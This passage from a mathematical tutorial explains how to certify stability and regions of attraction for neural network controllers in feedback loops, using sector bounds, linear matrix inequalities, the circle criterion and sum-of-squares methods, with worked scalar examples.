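$$v^1 = W^1x + b^1, \quad w^1 = \phi(v^1), \quad v^2 = W^2w^1 + b^2, \quad w^2 = \phi(v^2), \quad u = W^3w^2 + b^3.$$

Only the two equations with $\phi$ are nonlinear. The other three fit into a single constant matrix, which Yin and colleagues call $N$:

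$$\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v^1 \\ v^2 \end{bmatrix} =
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^3 & b^3 \\ W^1 & 0 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 & b^2 \end{bmatrix}}_{N}
\begin{bmatrix} x \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This rewriting is exact. The pendulum's policy has two states, 64 neurons, one torque and no biases, so its $N$ has 65 rows and 66 columns without the bias column. Additional layers add blocks below the diagonal.

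Biases disappear if one measures every signal as a deviation from its value at the equilibrium. From here on, $x$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ stand for such deviations, with $v$ and $w$ collecting all layers. Inserting $u$ into the plant equation gives

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B_w\,w(k), \qquad v(k) = C\,x(k) + D\,w(k),$$

$$B_w = B\begin{bmatrix} 0 & W^3\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} W^1 \\ 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W^2 & 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

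The loop is now a linear system whose output $v$ passes through separate scalar functions and comes back as $w$. This is Lur'e's problem with 64 nonlinear components instead of one. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) show in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that controllers with memory fit the same form, because $x$ can contain both the plant's state and the controller's.

### Sector bounds and slope bounds

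A function $\varphi$ lies in the *sector* $[\alpha, \beta]$ if

$$(\varphi(v) - \alpha v)(\beta v - \varphi(v)) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } v.$$

Its graph then runs between the lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the origin. It has *slopes* in $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$\alpha \le \frac{\varphi(v) - \varphi(v')}{v - v'} \le \beta \quad\text{for all } v \ne v'.$$

The sector bound limits the slopes of lines from the origin to points on the graph, whereas the slope bound limits the slopes of lines between any two points on the graph. If $\varphi(0) = 0$, a slope bound therefore implies the sector bound with the same numbers. The converse is false, since $v\sin^2 v$ always lies between 0 and $v$ but has unbounded slope.

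Both $\tanh$ and ReLU satisfy both bounds with $[0,1]$, but the bounds constrain different slopes. At $v = 1$, the line from the origin to the $\tanh$ curve has slope 0.76, while the curve has slope 0.42. For ReLU, a line from the origin to the graph has slope 0 or 1, while the line between the points at $v = -1$ and $v = 1$ has slope 0.5. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-v})$ equals 0.5 at zero, so it lies in no sector around the origin, although its slopes stay between 0 and 0.25. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* notes that a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number $a$ instead of setting them to zero, lies in the narrower sector $[a, 1]$.

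A sector bound centred on an equilibrium is enough to prove that the equilibrium is stable. If the network has biases, the centre can be any point $(v_*, \varphi(v_*))$ on the activation curve, and Yin and colleagues call the bound an offset sector. A slope bound gives an offset sector at every point on the curve, so it also works when the equilibrium is unknown.

### From inequalities to a matrix test

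For the sector $[0,1]$, the bound on neuron $i$ reads $w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0$. Multiply it by $2\lambda_i$, with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ of its own for each neuron, and add up the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, this gives

$$2\,w^\top\Lambda\,(v - w) \ge 0.$$

The aim is to show that $V(x) = x^\top Px$ decreases whenever $x$ and $w$ satisfy all the sector inequalities. Such a conditional statement is hard to check directly. The *S-procedure*, as Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) explain in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, replaces it by an unconditional one with multipliers:

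$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) + 2\,w^\top\Lambda\,(v - w) < 0 \quad\text{for all } (x, w) \neq 0.$$

As in the earlier example with one neuron, the added term is never negative for the real network, so the change in $V$ must be negative. For combinations of $x$ and $w$ that violate the sector bounds, the added term may be negative, so $V$ may increase. With a single inequality, the S-procedure has a suitable multiplier whenever the conditional statement is true, but with several inequalities there may be none even when the statement is true.

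Substituting the equations for $x(k+1)$ and $v$ turns the condition into

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top PA - P & A^\top PB_w + C^\top\Lambda \\ B_w^\top PA + \Lambda C & B_w^\top PB_w + \Lambda D + D^\top\Lambda - 2\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad P \succ 0.$$

If a solver finds such $P$ and $\Lambda$, then because the inequality is strict, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ with $V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) \le -\varepsilon|x(k)|^2$ along every trajectory. The state therefore converges exponentially to the equilibrium from every starting point.

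Once the weights are fixed, $A$, $B_w$, $C$ and $D$ are known and the test is linear in $P$ and $\Lambda$, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) and the search for $P$ and $\Lambda$ is convex. For a linear plant with two states and a policy with 64 neurons, $P$ has 3 unknowns, $\Lambda$ has 64, and the matrix has 66 rows. If the weights are also unknown, the problem is no longer convex, because $\Lambda C$ then contains products of multipliers and weights.

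Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give a version that also bounds how fast $V$ decays. They replace $-P$ in the upper left block with $-\rho^2P$, where $\rho < 1$, and conclude that $V(x(k)) \le \rho^{2k}\,V(x(0))$. For each fixed $\rho$ the condition is still an LMI, so one can lower $\rho$ until the test fails. Other sectors change only the added terms, which become $2\lambda_i(w_i - \alpha v_i)(\beta v_i - w_i)$. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses the test with sector terms of this form for networks that regulate frequency in small power grids.

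With slope-bounded activations, a solution to the matrix inequality also proves that any two trajectories converge to each other, as in the small-gain test for networks with biases, so the proof does not depend on where the equilibrium lies. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) uses this property for a loop that must hold the plant's output at a chosen reference value. Each reference has its own equilibrium, but the reference does not appear in the matrix inequality, so a single certificate covers all of them.

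### The scalar loop by hand

For $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) - c\,w(k)$ with $w = \tanh(x)$, the matrices are $A = 0.5$, $B_w = -c$, $C = 1$ and $D = 0$. Multiplying $P$ and $\lambda$ by a common positive factor changes nothing, so $P = 1$ is no restriction. The test matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & \lambda - c/2 \\ \lambda - c/2 & c^2 - 2\lambda \end{bmatrix}.$$

At $c = 1.4$, almost three times the small-gain limit, the multiplier $\lambda = 1.45$ gives

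$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & -0.94 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A symmetric two-by-two matrix is negative definite if its upper left entry is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the determinant is $0.705 - 0.5625 = 0.1425$, so the loop is globally stable. (In the first hand calculation, with $c = 1$, the multiplier of 2.5 corresponds to $2\lambda$ in this notation.)

The determinant is positive when $0.75(2\lambda - c^2) > (\lambda - c/2)^2$. Choosing $\lambda = c/2 + 0.75$ maximizes the left side minus the right, and the condition becomes $c^2 - c - 0.75 < 0$, which holds exactly for $-0.5 < c < 1.5$. The real loop loses stability at both ends of this range. A negative $c$ means that the policy pushes the state away from the origin. The test accounts for the sign of the feedback because the matrix contains $c$ itself, whereas the small-gain test uses only its magnitude.

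The version with a decay rate is equally sharp here. At $c = 1.4$, the smallest $\rho$ for which it succeeds is $0.9$, with $\lambda = 1.26$. No valid bound could be smaller, because $\tanh(x)$ is nearly $x$ close to the origin, so the loop multiplies the state by about $0.5 - 1.4 = -0.9$ in each step.

A second layer shows how the layers connect. Let $u = -1.4\tanh(\tanh(x))$, with one neuron per layer. Leaving out the biases,

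$$N = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1.4 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With $P = 1$, $\lambda_1 = 1.3$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.5$, the test matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & 1.3 & -0.7 \\ 1.3 & -2.6 & 1.5 \\ -0.7 & 1.5 & -1.04 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is again negative definite. The entry 1.5 next to the diagonal comes from the inequality $w_2(w_1 - w_2) \ge 0$, since the second neuron's input is the first neuron's output.

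These examples favour the test because each layer has only one neuron. The test does worse on the earlier network with two identical neurons whose outputs cancel, $u = c\,(\tanh(x) - \tanh(x)) = 0$. With the same plant, this loop is stable for every $c$. But the separate sector inequalities also allow $w_1 = x$ and $w_2 = 0$, which gives $u = cx$, so the test fails for $c \ge 0.5$. Ruling out such combinations requires constraints that link neurons.

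### Networks whose neurons feed one another

In a feedforward network, $D$ has nonzero blocks only below its diagonal, so one can compute $w$ layer by layer. Nothing in the stability proof depends on that pattern. If $D$ is an arbitrary matrix, neurons may feed one another in loops, and the network's output follows from an equation,

$$w = \phi(Dw + Cx + b),$$

that a computer has to solve at every time step. Researchers call such a network an implicit or equilibrium network. It is *well-posed* if the equation has exactly one solution $w$ for every input and every bias.

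Even a single ReLU neuron can have more than one possible output, or none, if it feeds back into itself. Let $w = \max(0,\, 2w + s)$. For $s = -1$, both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ are solutions, and for $s = 1$ there is no solution. A controller built on this equation would have two possible outputs in the first case and none in the second.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, prove that a network with slopes in $[0,1]$ is well-posed if some diagonal $\Lambda \succ 0$ satisfies

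$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

Uniqueness follows from the slope bound in two lines. Suppose two solutions for the same input differ by $\Delta w$. The neurons' inputs then differ by $\Delta v = D\,\Delta w$, and the slope bound requires

$$0 \le 2\,\Delta w^\top\Lambda\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) = -\Delta w^\top\big(2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda\big)\Delta w.$$

The right-hand side is negative unless $\Delta w = 0$. Revay and colleagues show that a solution exists because solving the network's equation is equivalent to minimizing a strongly convex function, which always has a minimizer.

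Other sufficient conditions are simpler but exclude more networks. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) assumes that the norm of $D$ is below one, which rules out an ordinary feedforward network with large weights between its layers. Calafiore and El Ghaoui take the absolute value of every entry of $D$ and require the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be below one. Feedforward networks always pass because that eigenvalue is zero for them, but a neuron that strongly inhibits itself does not. For example, the equation $w = \max(0, -5w + s)$ fails their condition, although it passes the condition with $\Lambda$ and its only solution for positive $s$ is $w = s/6$. Their stricter condition does guarantee that one can find $w$ by applying the equation repeatedly. For the self-inhibiting neuron, repetition from $w = 0$ alternates between $s$ and 0,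 so the controller needs a better solver.

A separate well-posedness check is unnecessary if the strict stability LMI has a solution and the slopes lie in $[0,1]$. The LMI's lower right block, $B_w^\top PB_w - (2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda)$, must be negative definite. Since $B_w^\top PB_w$ is positive semidefinite, $2\Lambda - \Lambda D - D^\top\Lambda$ must be positive definite, so the well-posedness condition holds. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) relies on the same implication. Calafiore and El Ghaoui use a non-strict LMI and therefore require well-posedness separately.

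### The circle criterion

For a single nonlinearity, the matrix test is equivalent to the circle criterion, a graphical test from the 1960s. Cut the scalar loop at the neuron and feed a sinusoid of frequency $\omega$ into the linear part. What comes out is a sinusoid of the same frequency with a different amplitude and phase, and one complex number $H(\omega)$ records both. With the minus sign of the feedback left out,

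$$H(\omega) = \frac{c}{e^{i\omega} - 0.5}.$$

As $\omega$ varies, this number traces a curve in the complex plane, the Nyquist plot. For the sector $[0,1]$, the criterion proves global stability if the linear part is stable and the curve stays to the right of the vertical line through $-1$. Here the curve is a circle that crosses the real axis at $2c$ and $-2c/3$. For positive $c$, it stays to the right of the line exactly when $c < 1.5$, the same limit as in the hand calculation. At $c = 1.4$, its leftmost point is $-0.93$.

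The circle criterion gets its name from sectors with a positive lower limit, for which the forbidden region is a disk instead of a half-plane. *Nonlinear integral extension of PID control with improved convergence* (2024) points out that one can convert either form into the other. The plot and the linear matrix inequality (LMI) agree because of the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, which translates conditions on all frequencies into conditions on a matrix $P$. With 64 neurons, $H(\omega)$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so a single curve can no longer show the test. The LMI still works, and solving it also determines the weight on each neuron's inequality.

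*On stability of linear dynamic systems with hysteresis feedback* (2020) describes the criterion's condition, staying out of the disk, as sufficient but not necessary for stability. This agrees with the earlier example of the saturating actuator.

### Why the plant must be stable without the neurons

Like the small-gain test, the circle criterion for the sector $[0,1]$ and the matrix test require a stable linear part. In these two tests, the restriction arises because the sector includes the line of slope zero, so the proof has to cover neurons that always output zero. In the matrix test, setting $w = 0$ removes the sector terms and leaves only $A^\top PA - P \prec 0$.

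At the opposite edge of the sector, where $w = v$ for every neuron, the sector terms vanish again, so $V$ must also decrease when the activations are left out and the policy becomes the linear map $W^3W^2W^1$. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves both requirements for a plant model that is itself a recurrent network under linear feedback. It shows that the global LMI has a solution only if the linear systems at the two edges are stable and share one quadratic Lyapunov function. By the same reasoning, $V$ must decrease for every linear loop obtained by replacing each neuron with its own constant gain between 0 and 1. With 64 neurons, setting each gain to either 0 or 1 already gives $2^{64}$ linear loops, and a single quadratic function must decrease for all of them.

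For some policies, this requirement rules out a proof that ought to exist. Take the unstable plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$ and a policy with two ReLU neurons,

$$u = -0.7\max(0, x) + 0.7\max(0, -x) = -0.7x.$$

The closed loop $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k)$ is stable, but the test fails because it must also cover the case where two neurons output zero. Requiring global stability of such policies is reasonable. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* proves that for a linear system in feedback with ReLU neurons and no biases, local and global asymptotic stability coincide. Scaling the initial state by any positive factor scales the whole trajectory by the same factor, so asymptotic stability near the origin extends to the whole state space.

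For policies with bounded output, the failure reflects a real limit. Calafiore and El Ghaoui study the plant $x(k+1) = 1.5\,x(k) + u(k)$ with inputs between $-1$ and 1. Their policy clips the command $-1.5x$ to this range, which two ReLU neurons with biases can implement exactly. From any start with $|x| \le 1$, the state reaches zero within two steps. At $x = 2$, the strongest allowed input only holds the state in place, and above that the state grows under any allowed input. A $\tanh$ network without a linear term also has bounded output, so it cannot globally stabilize an unstable linear plant.

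Adding a separate linear path to the policy, the remedy used with the small-gain test, also works here when the actuator has no hard limits. With $u = Kx + \pi(x)$, the zero in the upper left corner of $N$ becomes $K$. On the plant with factor 1.2, the matrix inequality test certifies the policy $u = -0.7x - c\tanh(x)$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1.5, while the small-gain test certifies it only for $c < 0.5$.

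The same remedy applies to integral action, in which the controller adds up past errors to remove a lasting offset. Without input, the stored sum stays constant. If it reaches the plant only through neurons, nothing drives it back to zero when the neurons are silent, so the LMI has no solution. La Bella and colleagues identify integral action as a case where the global condition can never hold. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues send the sum to the plant through a linear gain $k_\xi$ that bypasses the network. For the plant with factor 0.5 and its state as the output, this linear loop is stable for every $k_\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, so it can meet the requirement with silent neurons.

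Changing the activation function also helps, but only a little. A leaky ReLU with $a = 0.1$ has a nonzero output for every nonzero input, and on the plant with factor 1.2 the test certifies $u = -c\,\varphi(x)$ without any linear path. It does so only for $c$ between 2 and 2.2, because the gains $0.1c$ and $c$ must both stabilize the plant.

La Bella and colleagues consider the global condition often too conservative for practical use. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues add that a globally stabilizing network is unlikely, because designers train a policy on data from the states that matter for the task, and its behaviour outside that region is unpredictable. Stability in a limited region is also easier to prove. If the inputs of a $\tanh$ neuron stay between $-1$ and 1, its output lies in the sector $[0.76, 1]$, so the proof no longer has to cover a neuron that outputs zero for nonzero inputs.

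## Local bounds and the certified region of attraction

A $\tanh$ neuron has a narrower sector when its input is confined to a bounded interval, but a proof that uses this sector must also show that the input stays in that interval. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues combines both tasks in one convex problem.

### Sectors on an interval

If the input of a $\tanh$ neuron stays between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$, its output lies in the sector $[\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v,\ 1]$. The line from the origin to a point on the curve becomes flatter as the point moves outward, so the sector's lower limit is the slope of the line that ends at the edge of the interval. This limit is 0.92 for $\bar v = 0.5$, 0.48 for $\bar v = 2$ and 0.25 for $\bar v = 4$.

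The offset sectors for networks with biases become narrower in the same way. If $v_*$ is the neuron's input at the equilibrium, $\Delta v = v - v_*$ and $\Delta\varphi = \varphi(v) - \varphi(v_*)$, the condition for an *offset local sector* is

$$(\Delta\varphi - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta\varphi) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } v \in [\underline v, \bar v].$$

For $\tanh$, $\beta = 1$ is always valid, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of the slopes of the two chords from $v_*$ to the ends of the interval. For example, if $v_* = 1$ and the interval is $[0, 2]$, the chord to the right end has slope 0.20 and the chord to the left end has slope 0.76. No chord from $v_*$ within this interval has a slope above 0.76, so the tightest sector is $[0.20, 0.76]$. A slope bound on the same interval would have to be $[0.07, 1]$.

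Shortening the interval does not narrow the sector for a ReLU neuron whose equilibrium input is zero, because the neuron's slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. If the equilibrium input is $v_* = 1$ and inputs stay between $-1$ and 3, the sector narrows to $[0.5, 1]$. If the whole interval is positive, the neuron is exactly linear there.

### An unstable loop with one state

Local sectors can certify loops for which no global certificate exists. Consider

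$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad u = -0.8\tanh(x).$$

Near the origin, the loop multiplies the state by about 0.4 in each step. Far from the origin, the policy can supply at most 0.8, which is too little to stop a large state from growing.

Suppose that $|x| \le \bar v$, and write $\alpha$ for $\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$. With $V = x^2$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the sector $[\alpha, 1]$, the test matrix is

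$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.44 - 2\lambda\alpha & \lambda(1+\alpha) - 0.96 \\ \lambda(1+\alpha) - 0.96 & 0.64 - 2\lambda \end{bmatrix}.$$

For the global sector, $\alpha = 0$, and the upper left entry is 0.44 whatever the multiplier, so the test fails. For $\bar v = 3$, $\alpha$ is about 0.33, and $\lambda = 0.8$ gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.09 & 0.11 \\ 0.11 & -0.96 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is negative definite. The state therefore shrinks in every step as long as $|x| \le 3$, and because it shrinks, it never leaves that interval.

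A suitable $\lambda$ exists exactly when $\alpha > 0.25$. The loop multiplies the state by $1.2 - 0.8\tanh(x)/x$, and this factor is below 1 only if $\tanh(x)/x$ exceeds 0.25, which holds for $|x|$ below about 3.997. The test therefore certifies every starting state in that range. This range is the whole region of attraction, because the loop has two more equilibria at its endpoints and the state grows without limit beyond them.

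A test that uses slopes instead of sectors certifies a much smaller region. On the interval from $-\bar v$ to $\bar v$, the slopes of $\tanh$ lie between $1 - \tanh^2(\bar v)$ and 1. The slope test succeeds if the lower bound exceeds 0.25. This requires $\tanh^2(\bar v) < 0.75$, which means $|x| < 1.317$. Splitting off the best linear term and applying the small-gain test to the remainder's Lipschitz constant gives the same limit on $|x|$.

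The slope test proves a stronger property than convergence to zero, namely that any two trajectories get closer to each other in every step, and its bound is tight for that property. The property fails outside $|x| < 1.317$. For example, two trajectories that start at 2 and 2.1 move to 1.629 and 1.744, so their distance grows from 0.1 to 0.115, although both later converge to zero.

*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* uses local constraints of this kind, which compare pairs of inputs from given sets. For their controller with integral action, Pauli and colleagues compute such bounds around one nominal reference value. They obtain a set of pairs, each with a starting state and a reference, for which the loop converges to the matching equilibrium and the output reaches the reference.

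### From a box to an ellipsoid

For a whole network, Yin and colleagues begin with a box for the inputs of the first layer. The input of neuron $i$ may differ from its equilibrium value by at most $d_i$. Since that input is a weighted sum of the states, each neuron confines the state to a strip,

$$|W_i^1 x| \le d_i,$$

where $W_i^1$ is the $i$-th row of $W^1$ and $x$ is again measured from the equilibrium. The states that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope, a region with flat faces.

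The next step, called *interval bound propagation*, carries the box through the network. The activation function is increasing, so the ends of a neuron's input interval give the ends of its output interval. Let $c_j$ be the centre and $r_j$ the half-width of the output interval of neuron $j$ in the first layer. If $y$ is the row of $W^2$ that belongs to neuron $i$ of the second layer, the input of that neuron lies between

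$$\sum_j y_jc_j + b_i^2 - \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j y_jc_j + b_i^2 + \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j.$$

The bias $b_i^2$ appears because the centres here are actual values rather than deviations. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives every neuron an interval, and each interval gives an offset local sector $[\alpha_i, \beta_i]$.

These sectors replace $[0,1]$ in the matrix test of the previous section. The Lyapunov function is again $V = x^\top Px$, and the added term for neuron $i$ becomes $2\lambda_i(w_i - \alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i - w_i)$. This gives the first LMI.

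A second group of LMIs, one for each neuron of the first layer, keeps the ellipsoid $\mathcal E = \{x : x^\top Px \le 1\}$ inside the polytope:

$$\begin{bmatrix} d_i^2 & W_i^1 \\ W_i^{1\top} & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

On $\mathcal E$, the largest value of $W_i^1x$ is $\sqrt{W_i^1P^{-1}W_i^{1\top}}$, and the LMI holds exactly when this value is at most $d_i$. Deeper layers need no separate condition because their intervals follow from the first layer's. For a policy with two states and 32 neurons in the first layer, this condition adds 32 three-by-three LMIs. All the constraints remain linear in $P$ and the multipliers. To make the ellipsoid large, Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of $P$, which is the sum of $1/a^2$ over the ellipsoid's semi-axes $a$.

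### Why the argument is not circular

The proof looks circular at first. $V$ decreases because the sector bounds hold, the bounds hold because the state stays in the polytope, and the state stays there because $V$ decreases.

Induction on the time step resolves this. Suppose the state is in $\mathcal E$ at step $k$. Then it is also in the polytope, so the sector bounds hold at step $k$. Hence $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k)) \le 1$, and the next state is in $\mathcal E$ too. By induction, a trajectory that starts in $\mathcal E$ never leaves it, which means that $\mathcal E$ is *invariant*. The proof never relies on a bound for a later step. Since the sector bounds hold throughout the trajectory, $V$ decreases at every step and the state converges.

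States in the polytope but outside $\mathcal E$ have no such guarantee. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) point out in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* that a trajectory can start where a sector bound is valid and leave that region before it converges.

With more general functions than $x^\top Px$, a decrease without invariance may not even prove local stability. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the example $x(k+1) = 2x(k)$ with

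$$V(x) = \tfrac15(x-2)^2(x+2)^2.$$

This $V$ is never negative, and it decreases in one step from every nonzero state with $|x| \le \tfrac12$. But the system is unstable, since $V$ has a local maximum at the origin and decreases as the state moves away. A positive definite $P$ excludes this case, but methods that search among more general functions have to exclude it separately.

### The size of the box

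A small box gives narrow sectors, which make the first LMI easier to satisfy, but the ellipsoid has to fit inside the box. Enlarging the box makes room for a larger ellipsoid but also widens the sectors. The ellipsoid may then shrink, and eventually the LMI has no solution. Yin and colleagues suggest using the same $d$ for all neurons, trying a grid of values, and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

They applied the method to a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s. The model has four states, the policy has 64 neurons, and the proof also covers limited steering and an actuator error of up to 10 percent. With local sectors alone, the LMIs had a solution up to $d = 0.67$, where the first-layer neurons still lie in the sector $[0.87, 1]$. For the pendulum, whose nonlinear terms they treat as bounded uncertainties, they used $d = 0.1$, which gives the sector $[0.997, 1]$. In both examples, the proof therefore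 covers only states for which the first layer is close to linear, whereas the scalar loop allowed inputs up to 3.997. The deeper layers may have wider sectors, depending on the weights.

Using one $d$ for all neurons also limits the result. A neuron with large weights reaches its limit closer to the equilibrium, so its strip shrinks the polytope even when the other neurons could tolerate more. Choosing each $d_i$ separately would help, but a grid search over 32 numbers is infeasible. Cunis and Pfifer (2024), in *A semi-algebraic view on quadratic constraints for polynomial systems*, raise the same problem for local constraints in general, which depend on a good initial choice of the set. Making that choice becomes tedious or even intractable when the nonlinearity has many inputs.

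### Where exactness is lost

In the scalar loop, which has only one neuron, the box and the ellipsoid are the same interval. In larger loops they are different sets, and neurons can conflict with one another.

One can see the effect of additional neurons by writing the same policy with two of them:

$$u = -1.2\tanh(x) + 0.4\tanh(x).$$

Separate sectors allow combinations that cannot occur, as with the two cancelling neurons in the previous section. Here they allow $w_1 = \alpha x$ together with $w_2 = x$, which makes the next state $(1.6 - 1.2\alpha)\,x$. The test therefore requires $\alpha > 0.5$ instead of $\alpha > 0.25$, and the certified region shrinks from $|x| < 3.997$ to $|x| < 1.915$.

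Interval propagation discards the same kind of information between layers. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives the difference of two first-layer outputs, both equal to $\tanh(x)$. Its input is always zero, but for $|x| \le 1$ each output lies in $[-0.76, 0.76]$, so the propagation formula gives an input interval of $[-1.52, 1.52]$. The neuron then gets the sector $[0.60, 1]$ instead of an exact value. With 32 neurons in a layer, the formula computes the bound as if all of them reached their worst values at once, although two state variables determine all 32.

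An ellipsoid also fills a box poorly, and the fit gets worse as the number of states grows. The largest ball in a cube takes up 79 percent of the volume with two states, 31 percent with four and 8 percent with six. The corners may well belong to the region of attraction, but the certificate does not include them.

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) isolates the loss from quadratic Lyapunov functions. Its loop is simple enough to compute where a quadratic $V$ decreases without sector bounds, up to a numerical search over directions. For one controller setting, the largest certified ellipsoid contained 88.4 percent of randomly drawn starting states, and 0.52 percent diverged in simulation. About 11 percent therefore lay outside the ellipsoid but did not diverge. For another setting, the ellipsoid contained 99.99 percent, so the loss depends strongly on the loop.

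### Searching for the region and the proof together

Level sets of polynomials can take more shapes than ellipsoids. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and an SDP can search for such a representation. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, use this to let both $V$ and the multipliers be polynomials for continuous-time polynomial plants. Their procedure starts from a region of states instead of a box for the first layer. It computes the neurons' intervals and sectors from that region, shrinks the region until the SDP finds a $V$, and then searches for the largest level set of $V$ inside the region. Where an interval is wide, two overlapping sectors can replace one and follow the $\tanh$ curve more closely.

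They tested the procedure on an unstable plant with three states and a policy of five layers with five neurons each. Starting from a cube that extends 3 units in each direction, they found a certified region close to the true one, which they determined by exhaustive search. On a pendulum with a policy of the same size, a fourth-degree $V$ gave a clearly larger region than an earlier method with quadratic functions, and the test of Yin and colleagues gave no solution. Both policies have 25 neurons, fewer than half as many as Yin and colleagues' pendulum policy.

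Cunis and Pfifer dispense with the box. Their example is an unstable linear plant whose linear controller saturates when its command $v$ exceeds 1 in magnitude. The lost part of the command, $w = v - \mathrm{sat}(v)$, lies in the sector $[0,1]$, but the upper line $w = v$ means that the actuator delivers nothing, so the global test fails. They replace this sector by two copies, shifted to the points where saturation begins:

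$$w\,(v - 1 - w) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w\,(v + 1 - w) \ge 0.$$

Both inequalities hold for every $v$. Together they imply that $w = 0$ when $|v| \le 1$ and that $w$ lies between 0 and $v-1$ when $v > 1$, which rules out an actuator that delivers nothing.

The improvement requires multipliers that vary with the state and with $w$. If both inequalities receive the same constant weight, they add up to a multiple of $w(v-w) \ge 0$, the original sector. Different constant weights leave a term proportional to $w$, which outweighs all the quadratic terms near the origin, so the proof fails. Polynomial multipliers allow each inequality to be weighted more heavily where it is more informative.

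To compare methods, Cunis and Pfifer measured the largest ellipse of a fixed shape that fits in the certified region. Its size was 2.99 with the best local sector and 8.73 with the two shifted sectors. A specialized method for linear plants with one saturated input reached 10.77. The new test certifies most of what the specialized method does, and it also applies to polynomial plants. However, the search is no longer convex and took 250 rounds of optimizing some unknowns while fixing the others. The method suits $\tanh$ and ReLU neurons in principle, but the published example has a single saturation and no neural network.

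Detailleur and colleagues instead treat the region as an unknown. The usual procedure is to fix a set, find $V$, and then look for a level set of $V$ inside it. They criticize this procedure because it offers no systematic way to enlarge the set and because the optimizer chooses $V$ without regard to the size of the final region. Their algorithm starts with a small ellipsoid from the linearized loop and alternates between two problems. The first enlarges the current set without changing its shape, and the second changes the shape while requiring the new set to contain the old one. Each solution is a complete certificate, so stopping early still gives a valid region.

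Their description of a ReLU neuron with input $v$ and output $w$ gives nothing away, since

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w - v \ge 0, \qquad w\,(w - v) = 0$$

holds only for $w = \max(0, v)$. For smooth activations they propose replacing $\tanh$ in new policies by $cv/\sqrt{1 + (cv)^2}$, a similar curve that polynomial conditions can also describe exactly.

The test case was an unstable plant with two states and a control input limited to $\pm1$. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons imitated a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds because the solver reached its numerical tolerance. The certified region was smaller than the set of states the original controller could handle, but it contained some states outside that set. The search used sixth-degree polynomials even for this small network.

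Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues bound the whole network at once instead of using a separate sector for each neuron. They carry linear upper and lower bounds through the layers to obtain matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ with $\Sigma_1y \le \pi(y) \le \Sigma_2y$ for all measurements $y$ in a chosen set. Their plants are positive systems, whose states never become negative. Aizerman's conjecture is true for these systems, so it is enough to check the two linear loops at the ends of the sector. They report larger regions of attraction and faster computation than tests with integral quadratic constraints.

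The estimates of the region of attraction are less well supported than the sector bound. One estimate includes every starting state whose output is small enough, but states that don't appear in the output can increase it later. In the positive system $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$ with output $x_1$, the trajectory from $(0, 100)$ starts with zero output, but its output later reaches about 37, which may be far outside the set where the sector bound holds. The other estimate checks that $V$ decreases only at sampled points on the boundary. Using the largest level set of $V$ inside the set where the sector bound holds would fix both problems.

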